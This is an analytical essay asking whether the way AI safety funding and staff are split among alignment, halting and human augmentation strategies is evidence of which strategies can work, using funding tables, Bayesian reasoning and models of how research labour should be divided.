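# Does Where Money and People Go Show Which AI Safety Strategies Can Work?

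## The inference and what it assumes

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Part of the field deals with the danger that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. People who worry about this disagree about what to do. Some want to make advanced AI safe (alignment), some want governments to stop or restrict its development (halting), and a few want to raise human mental abilities first (augmentation). Each of these is a strategy, meaning a high-level plan for avoiding catastrophe from advanced AI.

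Most of the field's money and staff go to alignment and related work, much less goes to halting, and very little goes to augmentation. Coefficient Giving, the field's biggest philanthropic funder (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety work in 2026. One inference from this allocation, the way money and working time divide among strategies, is that alignment is probably the option that can work, because well-informed people looked at the options and backed it. The inference is plausible, but it needs several assumptions to be true at once, and some of them are doubtful.

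### The three strategies

Alignment is technical work to make advanced AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It is difficult because engineers do not write a model's goals by hand. An automated training process sets billions of numerical weights, and nobody can reliably determine the model's goals from them. Alignment has still gone better than many researchers feared. Training on huge amounts of human text gave models a working understanding of human values, and developers can find mistakes in one model and correct them in the next, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. But Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, told the publication that the field was still working "on easy mode" because its models were not yet really superhuman.

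Resolution is a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Its staff plan to have AI systems do part of the theoretical work on alignment, alongside small and medium-sized experiments. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the group describes its purpose as faster progress towards "higher-confidence alignment", or else evidence of why alignment is hard. A donor who suspected that alignment was hopeless could sensibly fund Resolution to find out, so the grant alone does not show that the donor expects alignment to succeed.

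A halting strategy means stopping, pausing or legally limiting the development of more powerful AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff are pessimistic about alignment, has drafted a treaty to do this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and monitor runs above 10²². Some existing models exceeded that limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. States would also move any cluster of AI chips larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities. The plan focuses on chips because only a handful of companies make them, so they are easier to police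 than software. Better algorithms would let developers do more with less computing, so the draft also restricts some research.

Augmentation means raising human intelligence or judgement so that people can handle advanced AI better. Many of its supporters are alignment pessimists. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that alignment is probably solvable in principle but looks far beyond what today's researchers could achieve on the first critical try. Smarter people might succeed, or, if they couldn't, might at least design better treaties and institutions.

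The Berkeley Genomics Project works on one route to this, reprogenetics, which is the use of genetics and reproductive technology to let parents make genomic choices for their future children. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen founded the project in late 2024, according to Mother Jones (2026). It mostly builds a field around the more speculative technologies. *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* explains that it leaves DNA sequencing, embryo selection and the like to the research fields and companies already working on them.

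The obvious problem with reprogenetics is that the children need time to grow up. An *FAQ* in defence of the idea concedes that it is almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of thinking) arrives within 15 years. It defends the work partly with arithmetic. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, given that it has not arrived already, the chance that it arrives between year 40 and year 50 is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. Moving a rescue from year 50 to year 40 would remove that much risk, and with a 10% yearly chance it would still remove about 1%. The arithmetic is correct, but a sceptical funder would doubt its assumptions that augmentation would rescue the world once it came and that work done now could bring it forward by a decade.

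The strategies are not strict rivals. A halt would buy time for alignment research, and augmentation is largely a plan for producing better alignment researchers. A grant to one strategy therefore doesn't imply that the funder rejects the others, which makes the allocation hard to interpret as a choice among them.

### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the inference goes like this:

1. Funders and researchers have information about which strategies can work.
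2. They act on that information when they give money or choose jobs.
3. Their choices are independent enough of one another for the separate pieces of information to add up.
4. Therefore each strategy's share of money and staff tracks its viability, the chance that it would achieve its aim if people pursued it with adequate resources.

Only a weak reading of "tracks" deserves a serious test, namely that a large share of the money or people is some evidence that a strategy is viable. Hardly anyone would claim the stronger reading, that a strategy with ten times the money is ten times as likely to succeed.

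Funders plausibly know things that outsiders don't, because grantmakers read proposals, talk to the people who write them, and see failures that are never published. A Coefficient Giving post describes the organisation's dollar figures as "a proxy" for the number of good opportunities its staff are finding. But the post also identifies staff time as the main limit on the organisation's impact, so the totals also depend on how many hours its grantmakers have. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving, wrote that even the AI-focused staff disagree a good deal about which grants to recommend, and that they have never decided by majority vote. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so even a very large grant may reflect the judgement of very few people.

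Funders also act for reasons other than what they know about which strategies work. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money. It told the grantmakers there that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. A donor is entitled to that preference, but it isn't evidence of whether the advocacy would succeed.

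Independence matters here for the same reason it does when averaging a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox. Errors tend to cancel when people make them separately, but averaging a thousand guesses is little better than using one if everyone heard the same wrong number beforehand.

### Who does the allocating

Philanthropies are the most visible allocators. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* profiles thirteen funders, of which Coefficient Giving is by far the largest, and their priorities differ. Jaan Tallinn finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and his priorities include legal restrictions on AI and using AI to assist human intelligence. In 2026 the fund also ran a small grant round for human self-enhancement.

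Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, allocate salaries and computing power. Inside a lab, safety research competes for computing power with research on making models more capable and services to paying customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats this competition as a problem for a regulator to solve, because how a lab divides its computing power affects both public danger and what customers receive.

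Governments also pay for research. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has announced the first 60 grants of its Alignment Project. Its backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic, so the project combines government, charitable and corporate money. Someone counting carelessly would treat this as three separate endorsements of alignment.

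Researchers choose what to work on, and their choices can change quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations, the most theoretical branch of safety research, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from a combined 18% to 60%. The change followed the field's move towards large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which gave researchers something to attack and safeguard. That is a good reason to change topic, but it doesn't show that agent foundations cannot work. A branch's share of papers can also collapse just because other branches grew.

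### What a share can reflect besides viability

Traction is the money, staff, political support or adoption that a strategy has now. The MIRI draft shows how far traction can differ from viability. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if states implemented it today, but their abstract also says that the political will for it does not exist. Traction can also change quickly. In September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), described him as the first prominent American politician to call for one. The bill would set prison terms of up to 20 years for violators, according to Sanders's Senate office. The announcement gave halting political support that a table of philanthropic grants would not show.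 MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft says that policies in general often lack political will until they suddenly have it.

Political support complicates the definition of viability, which assumes adequate resources. For a treaty, the scarce resource is governments' willingness to sign and keep it. Halting looks viable almost by definition if we assume governments are fully willing, while no treaty is ever viable if we assume they are completely unwilling. The fair test is probably whether a serious, well-resourced campaign could win their support, and whether the treaty would then hold.

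Marginal return is what the next dollar or worker adds, not what the whole effort achieves. The *FAQ* on reprogenetics asks whether you would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the 3rd working on accelerating human intelligence amplification. To take invented numbers, if alignment has a viability of 40% and augmentation 10%, one more worker might add a thousandth of a percentage point to alignment's chances and a hundredth of a point to augmentation's. The next worker would then do ten times as much good in augmentation, even though alignment is four times as likely to work. Coefficient Giving aims at problems that are important and neglected, and how neglected a problem is depends on how much others are already doing. A funder with that aim may pass over a viable strategy because the strategy already has enough money. The funder may also spend less than it would like because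 it finds few promising opportunities. Muehlhauser wrote that in right-of-centre AI policy, years of searching had turned up only a few, and money was not the constraint.

Funders may pay for a strategy without expecting it to succeed, because a long shot can be worth a lot of money when the stakes are this high. Muehlhauser works for an organisation that funds a great deal of alignment research. Yet his own first-hand judgement since 2010 has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, probably everyone dies or loses power, though he is more agnostic after giving weight to other people's opinions.

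Beliefs can also be wrong, or change when the facts have not. Transformer reported that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. However good his reasons, the actual difficulty of alignment had not changed. The same article reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, so a drop in the number of alignment researchers can reflect confidence in alignment.

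### How far an observation should move a belief

The allocation of money and people still has some value as evidence. The standard way to measure how strong that evidence is is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Take the claim that alignment is viable, and suppose that someone gives it a 30% chance before looking at any funding data. The observation is that alignment gets most of the money. Suppose this would happen 60% of the time if alignment were viable and 40% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. To apply it, one converts the starting probability into odds, multiplies, and converts back:

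- prior odds: 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43
- posterior odds: 0.43 × 1.5 ≈ 0.64
- posterior probability: 0.64 / (1 + 0.64) ≈ 39%

So the belief rises from 30% to about 39%. A ratio of 6 would raise it to 72%, and a ratio of 1 would leave it unchanged. The ratio can also fall below 1. Someone who thought the main funders systematically avoid the most effective work would treat a large share of their money as evidence against a strategy.

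Most of the disagreement is over the 40%. Everyone expects money to flow to alignment if alignment can work. The harder thing to estimate is how much would flow there anyway, because it suits the labs, say, or because one big donor happens to like it. The more likely that is, the closer the ratio comes to 1. Settling on a figure takes a series of checks, roughly in this order:

1. Measure the allocation, including the money and people that grant databases miss.
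2. Work out how well-informed funders would divide their money if they cared only about results.
3. Count how many independent judgements the money represents, given that one funder supplies so much of it.
4. Look for herding, which is following other people's choices instead of one's own information.
5. Ask what frontier labs have reason to fund whether or not it would prevent a catastrophe.
6. Ask whether legible work, the kind whose quality and progress an outsider can easily judge, gets more than its share.
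7. Compare past allocations with what the work later achieved.
8. Combine the answers into a likelihood ratio and apply it.

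## Measuring where money and people go

Figures on AI safety spending come from grant databases, funders' announcements, job adverts and, for one fund, private correspondence. Manifund combines them in its funder bulletin. The table below gives the figures from the 1 November 2026 edition, and its last column shows how reliable each 2026 forecast is.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
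|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its own announcement |
| OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250M | Estimate; no list of its AI grants yet |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page, since deleted |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | $100M | An "up to" figure for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation (pooled fund, UK and Sweden) | unknown | $100M | Target in a job advert |
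| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Results of its main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons (new pooled fund) | $0 | $45M | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private correspondence |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact (training organisation) | $0 | $11M | Running total, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (German) | unknown | about $10M | A €50M pledge over three to seven years |
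| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Ten months of giving, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Mostly money left by its predecessor |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but neither total is reliable because some dollars appear twice. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave away $1.75 million through Manifund's platform in 2025, and the $6 million in Manifund's own row presumably includes that money. Manifund thinks these overlaps don't change the overall picture, which seems right because the rows involved are small.

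Missing grants matter more. When Manifund checked Coefficient Giving's public database, it could not find the Resolution grant, a grant of more than $70 million to the research nonprofit Redwood Research, or $10 million for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. The entries also change. The 2025 total for one of Coefficient's two relevant funds fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

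The two figures in Coefficient's row don't measure the same thing either. Manifund got $409 million by adding up two funds in the database. The $1 billion comes from an announcement about technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting, training and supporting people in the field). Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 total on the same basis at $351 million, so its giving will roughly triple, somewhat faster growth than the table suggests.

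These are also commitments, and many cover several years. Redwood's money is for two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is for three. Some of the "2026" money will therefore pay salaries in 2028 and 2029. Funders are also not very good at predicting their own giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14–28 million, then recommended $63 million.

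Manifund also runs Trace, a public database of grants. It listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding when *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026, and $3.5 billion by 1 November. Trace is useful for looking up who funded an organisation but unreliable for dividing money by strategy, because Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some fund totals are guesses. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, individual grants make up only 9% of the $47 million that Trace records.

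### Government money

The bulletin has no row for governments. Britain's Alignment Project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and now has £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It received more than 800 applications in its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million.

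Other government figures are harder to turn into annual spending. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, the body that later became UK AISI. One estimate of the field's total funding for 2024 counted this as $20 million a year, with a note that the number of years was unclear. In the United States, the National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on safety research across 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. A newer American programme, AI Forge, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control.

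Estimates of academic funding for AI safety depend heavily on which academics are counted. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey last updated in January 2025, estimated that academia adds between $220,000 and $64 million a year to the money from the usual safety philanthropies. The low figure includes only academics with ties to effective altruism, the movement behind much of the field's early philanthropy, while the high figure includes other academics too. The survey's final estimate was about $1 million in a normal year.

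### Three totals for the same funder in the same year

Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million in 2024. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an independent count from the funder's grants database, found $28 million, though the two figures can both be right.

The independent count covers the grants that the funder labelled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", except those on policy, grouped by research area, usually from the grant's name alone. It includes only part of the year, probably about ten months, since its full-year projections are about a fifth higher than the recorded amounts. Scaling up the $28 million in the same way gives about $34 million.

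A third figure comes from *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, in which the funder's chief executive put 2024 commitments to technical safety research projects at roughly $50 million (Berger, 2025). The database generally leaves out money that the organisation directs for donors other than Good Ventures, and those donors supplied about 15% of its funds that year across all causes. Late entries and classification errors could account for the rest of the gap between $34 million and $50 million.

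That leaves a gap of $118 million between Berger's figure and the $168 million. Most of it is probably fieldbuilding and security. A separate programme at the funder paid for courses, career coaching, mentorship and media, and a search for grants labelled as AI risk would have missed its grants. Governance also had its own team, and it is unclear whether the larger total includes any governance money.

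Even $50 million overstates spending on alignment in the strict sense. About $25 million of the year's technical spending went to benchmarks for AI agents, or standard tests of what models can do. These help people anticipate danger, but they don't make a model safer. Excluding them leaves roughly $25 million for research on making models safe, or 15% of the headline total.

Berger thought in hindsight that the organisation had spent too slowly on technical safety. Of the two main reasons he gave for the slow spending, disappointing returns from earlier grants and difficulty hiring senior staff, only the first is a judgement about the research.

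Mixing definitions can also create false trends. The funding survey counted only work on risks from advanced AI and put Open Philanthropy's 2023 spending at about $46 million. Comparing that with $168 million for 2024 suggests that the funder's giving more than tripled in a year, but much of the increase could come from the change of definition.

The largest gap in the data is the labs' own spending. The same survey estimated it by multiplying the size of each company's safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover overheads and computing. The estimate was $32 million a year for four companies, with a range of $19–54 million, but it is far out of date because it assumed that Anthropic had 164 employees.

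### Counting people

Staff numbers avoid some of these problems, since a person is harder to count twice than a dollar. A researcher estimated in 2025 that the field had the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. He listed 70 technical organisations, 67 of them still active, and 49 non-technical ones. For each, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published research, then made an intuitive guess at the number of staff.

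Several things suggest that the count is too low. It includes dedicated safety teams but misses people who spend only part of their time on safety, an omission that matters most at the labs. It listed 30 people at Google DeepMind, for instance, but one reader believed the safety team had more than 40. Another reader noticed that each new version of the count also raised the numbers for earlier years, apparently because previous versions had missed people. He suggested that if this pattern continued, the true technical figure could be 50–100% higher than the current one, or 900 to 1,200 people.

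That correction is probably too large. Some of the upward revision came from a shortcut in the new model, which gives every organisation its present staff for every year since it was founded. The list also included one organisation twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. Still, the count is more than a year old and funding has grown very quickly since, so the real number in late 2026 is almost certainly higher.

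The number of non-technical staff appears to have grown faster than the number of technical staff. The same researcher estimated that there were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical people in 2022, so the non-technical share rose from a quarter to almost half. Part of the rise may be due to the newer estimate using a longer list of organisations. Few of the 500 non-technical staff work on halting AI. Most AI policy staff work on subjects such as testing rules, standards and forecasts, which a government might want even if it never restricted development.

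### Counting papers

Another study used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted between 2019 and mid-2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was the largest area with 657 papers. Alignment training, teaching models to behave as intended, had 457. Adversarial robustness, resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail, had 298. The smallest areas were agent foundations with 27 papers, policy and governance with 26, and control with 9. Control is research on getting useful work out of AI systems safely even if they have harmful goals.

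These numbers are some evidence about the balance within technical research but almost none about the balance between strategies. Policy researchers mostly write reports, campaigners write to politicians, and many safety researchers publish online without submitting to a conference. Augmentation has no category, and a study of embryo selection would be unlikely to appear at a machine-learning conference.

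The study found that universities and companies outside the usual safety network produce most of the safety papers, a pattern that grant data would miss. Only about 600 of the papers had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 out of 954 did, or 16%. The search may have missed a tenth of the links, but that doesn't change the conclusion. Grants from the funders in the table usually aren't what drives the researchers outside this network.

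### Dividing the money by strategy

No funder in the table reports its giving by strategy, so anyone who wants the split has to assemble it by hand.

The $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 is a reasonable upper figure for its alignment funding, though it also includes security and fieldbuilding. Technical research made up about 30% of the equivalent total in 2024, and the same share in 2026 would be about $300 million. The actual figure may well be higher, since the Resolution grant alone would account for more than half of that $300 million.

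Among organisations that favour halting AI development, MIRI has the clearest accounts. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, and its median budget projection for 2026 was $8 million. By comparison, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, an alignment organisation, received commitments in 2025 worth about four times what MIRI expected to spend that year.

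Measuring MIRI by its income gives a different result from measuring it by its budget. MIRI set out to raise $6 million in December 2025 and got $3.4 million, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, which brought the total to $16.3 million, about twice a year's budget. Before this, MIRI had been running down its savings, and its *Independent Auditors Report for 2025* (2026) shows current assets falling from $14.9 million to $12 million over the year. About 350 donors together gave $1.8 million in the fundraiser, so Moskovitz's decision alone did far more than all of theirs to change how well funded halting looks.

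ControlAI campaigns for an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI). It had fewer than 15 staff in 2025, and its budget is unknown. If we assume each person cost $200,000, the payroll would be less than $3 million. In *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, the group estimates that $50 million a year would give it roughly a 10% chance of securing a ban, and that a 30% chance would take about $500 million. These are guesses by an organisation that is asking for the money, and some readers thought them far too optimistic. But they show how far the group is from the budget it thinks would give its strategy a real test.

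PauseAI, a protest movement that wants a pause in AI development, has to be recorded as unknown. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, is hard to classify. It made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025, but the two largest went to a research centre on AI risk management and an association for safe and ethical AI, and neither is clearly meant to help halt AI development. A list of grants also leaves out the institute's own campaigning and its reserves, and the institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million in 2021.

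The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports some work on restricting AI. About $29 million of the $34 million it allocated in 2025 went to AI organisations, but nobody has broken down that $29 million by strategy.

Public First Action, an American group that supports AI regulation and runs several political action committees, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Regulating AI falls far short of halting it, but a legislature that won't pass modest safeguards is unlikely to pass a ban, so there is a case for counting at least some of this political money.

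The only figure for augmentation is the $2–4 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside for its 2026 round on human self-enhancement and empowerment. The fund had not published the results by 1 November, and some of the money may go to projects that have little to do with intelligence. The Berkeley Genomics Project's budget is unknown. Spending by companies that sell embryo screening shouldn't be counted, since their customers aren't trying to prevent an AI catastrophe.

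| Strategy | Narrow count | Wide count | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | about $300M: Coefficient's technical research, if the 2024 share held | over $1B: all of Coefficient's technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Other funders' shares; labs' own spending |
| Halting | $8M: MIRI's budget | about $98M: adding ControlAI at $3M, all of the Future of Life Institute's grants and Public First Action | PauseAI; ControlAI's real budget; the Future of Life Institute's campaigns |
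| Augmentation | $2–4M: one grant round | $2–4M | Berkeley Genomics Project; other private donors |

The rows mix annual budgets, multi-year commitments and money raised to date, so they support only a rough comparison. Alignment gets nearly 40 times as much as halting when both are counted narrowly, and about 10 times as much when both are counted widely. Comparing the wide count for alignment with the narrow count for halting raises the ratio to 125 to 1, while the reverse lowers it to about 3 to 1. Alignment comes first in every case. Halting's lead over augmentation is less certain, at least on the narrow count, because a few million dollars from an unlisted donor could reverse it.

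### How the ranking changes

Within technical safety, the ranking of research areas depends heavily on the measure. Interpretability has the most conference papers, at 28%. Evaluations received the most money from Open Philanthropy in roughly the first ten months of 2024, with 68% of its technical safety funding, mostly because of a single call for proposals on benchmarks. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities account for just 2% of the papers. Control ranks thirteenth of the study's seventeen areas by papers, yet Redwood Research, which pioneered it, has just received one of the largest grants in the field.

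The choice of year also matters. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that Open Philanthropy's technical grants, excluding evaluations, fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023, and projected $11 million for 2024. Someone who judged technical alignment by its funding would have grown more pessimistic about it during those years, then had to reverse that judgment in 2025.

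Alignment's lead is large in money, overwhelming in conference papers and much smaller in people, at least when all non-technical staff are compared with technical staff. Counting only the non-technical staff who work for a halt would widen the gap in people, but nobody has published that number.

Ranking the strategies by political support gives a different order. An outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach*, found that about three full-time policy advisers had persuaded 125 British parliamentarians to sign a statement in sixteen months. The statement recognises extinction risk from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but not for a ban. ControlAI's payroll for this work was probably a tiny fraction of Coefficient Giving's budget.

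## What well-informed funders would do

Alignment receives more money than either halting or augmentation by every count. What we can infer from this depends on how funders choose, so this section starts with an ideal case, in which funders know the field well, care only about results and can pay for whatever they like.

### The case for trusting funders

There is a strong case for taking funders' choices seriously. Grantmakers work full-time on questions that most people consider only briefly. They read unpublished plans and can compare many proposals for the same kind of work. After reading hundreds of proposals, a grantmaker can probably tell better than an outsider which approaches no longer produce new ideas.

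Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropy, also seems to care about results. It says that it puts impact ahead of moving money when the two conflict, and that it will keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. It has also given up one possible financial motive. Manifund reports that when Coefficient Giving invests in for-profit AI companies, it donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no stake in companies its policy grants might affect.

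Combining several people's judgements can draw on knowledge that no one person has. In the grant process that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes, several recommenders each estimate how much good successive amounts of money would do if given to each applicant. An algorithm then allocates money for each recommender in turn, starting with whatever that person values most. If one recommender understands computer chips and another understands Congress, the resulting grants draw on both. By 2025 the recommenders were also revising their figures after talking to each other, and the process included a simulated recommender that used the average of their inputs, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

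A donor who drops a grantee, or a researcher who changes jobs, passes on a little of what they know. Prices pool information in a similar way. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and manufacturers on another continent use less of it without hearing about the flood.

Funders sometimes change their plans in response to what they learn. The organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round expected to give $2–4 million through its Freedom Track. That track ended up with $31 million, more than either of the other two. A second funder joined that year, which may explain some of the increase, but the split between tracks was clearly not fixed in advance.

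But the comparison with prices is weak in one respect. A trader who keeps misjudging copper loses money and eventually has to stop trading, but a funder who backs the wrong AI strategy may not find out for decades and can keep spending in the meantime.

### How ideal funders would split the money

Perfect funders would move money from alignment to halting as long as the next dollar did more good in halting, and would stop when the marginal returns were equal. Each strategy's share would then depend on what the work costs and how soon its returns diminish, as well as on whether it can succeed, so the shares wouldn't be proportional to viability.

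A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose that spending x on a strategy gives it this chance of success:

p(1 − e^(−x/c))

Here p is the strategy's viability, meaning its chance of success with unlimited money. The number c measures the strategy's cost, and spending that amount raises the chance of success about 63% of the way to p. Each extra unit of money raises the chance by less than the one before.

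A funder has 100 units to divide between an expensive strategy with c = 50 and a cheap one with c = 5. Both have p = 0.2, so they are equally viable. The marginal return is the slope of the curve, (p/c)e^(−x/c). If the expensive strategy gets x and the cheap one gets the rest, the best split makes the two slopes equal:

(0.2/50)e^(−x/50) = (0.2/5)e^(−(100−x)/5)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives 20 − 0.22x = ln 10, so x is about 80.4. The expensive strategy gets roughly 80 units and the cheap one 20.

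With those shares, the cheap strategy has the better chance of success, 19.6% against 16%, because 20 units are enough to realise nearly all its potential. An outsider who took the shares as a measure of viability would wrongly conclude that the expensive strategy is four times as promising.

The calculation adds the two chances together, which is right if the strategies can't both succeed. If they succeed or fail independently and one success is enough, the best split changes by only about 0.2 units. Other changes matter more:

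| Change to the example | Expensive strategy | Cheap strategy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 |
| Cheap strategy's p doubles to 0.4 | 77 | 23 |
| Cheap strategy's p falls to 0.05 | 87 | 13 |
| Budget falls to 10 units | 0 | 10 |

Raising the cheap strategy's viability eightfold, from 0.05 to 0.4, only raises its share from 13 to 23. The size of the budget has a much bigger effect. With 10 units to spend, the funder should put everything into the cheap strategy, which keeps the larger share until the budget reaches about 26 units. As a field grows, most of its spending can therefore move from one strategy to another without anyone changing their mind about either.

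A very lopsided split would be stronger evidence about which strategies can work. Suppose ideal funders facing these costs gave the expensive strategy 40 times as much as the cheap one, which is roughly alignment's lead over halting on a narrow count. The cheap strategy's p would then have to be below 0.5%. If the two strategies were equally viable, cost alone could produce that ratio only if one cost about 140 times as much as the other, rather than 10 times. So if ideal funders had chosen the actual split, it would be real evidence against halting.

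Nobody knows p or c for the real strategies, and an outsider would need estimates of both for every strategy to work backwards from shares to viability. ControlAI guesses that a ban on superintelligence has a 10% chance at $50 million a year and a 30% chance at $500 million. These guesses fit the formula with a p of about 0.31 and a c of about $126 million a year, but the fit does little to support the formula, since almost any two guesses would fit a curve with two adjustable numbers.

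### How a research community should divide its work

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem with workers instead of money. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, uses the same curve and tells a story about chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method gives an individual chemist better odds, so everyone uses it. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure.

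Kitcher would divide the chemists between the two methods. His formula for the number who should use the better method is N/2 + (c/2) ln(p₁/p₂), where N is the number of workers, p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' potential chances of success, and c, which is the same for both methods, measures how slowly extra workers raise a method's chance of success. With 100 chemists, c = 5, and chances of 0.4 and 0.2, the best split is about 52 to 48, even though one method is twice as promising. This split gives the community almost a 60% chance of success, compared with 40% if everyone uses the better method. The weaker method should get nobody only if there are very few workers, extra workers help very slowly, or the gap in promise is enormous.

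So people can be right to work on an approach they think is inferior. Kitcher's example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks it was better for geology that they did. Similarly, someone's choice of AI safety strategy may show where they think one more person would be useful, which may not be the strategy they think is most likely to work.

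No planner assigns scientists to methods, so Kitcher asks whether ambition could lead them to divide themselves among methods. Suppose one chemist will win a prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Chemists will leave a crowded method for a less crowded one until their chances of winning are about the same in both. When both methods have nearly all the workers they can use, this divides people in proportion to p. In the example, 67 chemists choose the better method and 33 choose the weaker one.

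An outsider would therefore learn more about viability from selfish prize-seekers than from an ideal planner, because the prize-seekers' 2-to-1 split matches the true ratio and the planner's 52–48 split doesn't. But this depends on both strategies being close to their full potential. In the earlier example with equal viability and unequal costs, the expensive strategy is far from its full potential. Prize-seekers would split about 32 to 68 between the expensive strategy and the cheap one, while the ideal funder would split 80 to 20. To interpret a share, an outsider has to know what the people behind it want as well as what the work costs.

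Michael Strevens takes the idea further in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He argues that giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first helps science allocate effort among research programmes in a way that benefits society. AI safety has no close equivalent for its overall goal, because it may never be clear that anyone prevented a catastrophe, let alone who did it first.

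These results also assume that people know what everyone else is doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with the same maximum chance of success, one of which needed more workers to reach it. The scientists divided themselves well when each could see all the others' choices. When they could see fewer, more of them chose the project that needed fewer workers, and when they could see few enough, all of them did. Someone who sees only a few colleagues will underestimate how many people are already on the easy project, and so overestimate how much they would add by joining it. Disagreement about the projects' difficulty mattered less, and misplaced between 1% and 7% of the scientists in the main test.

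AI safety funders have a similar problem, because many large grants don't appear in public databases. But the error in the simulation favours work that needs few people. This bias could explain alignment's lead only if alignment is the easier project, which most alignment researchers would doubt.

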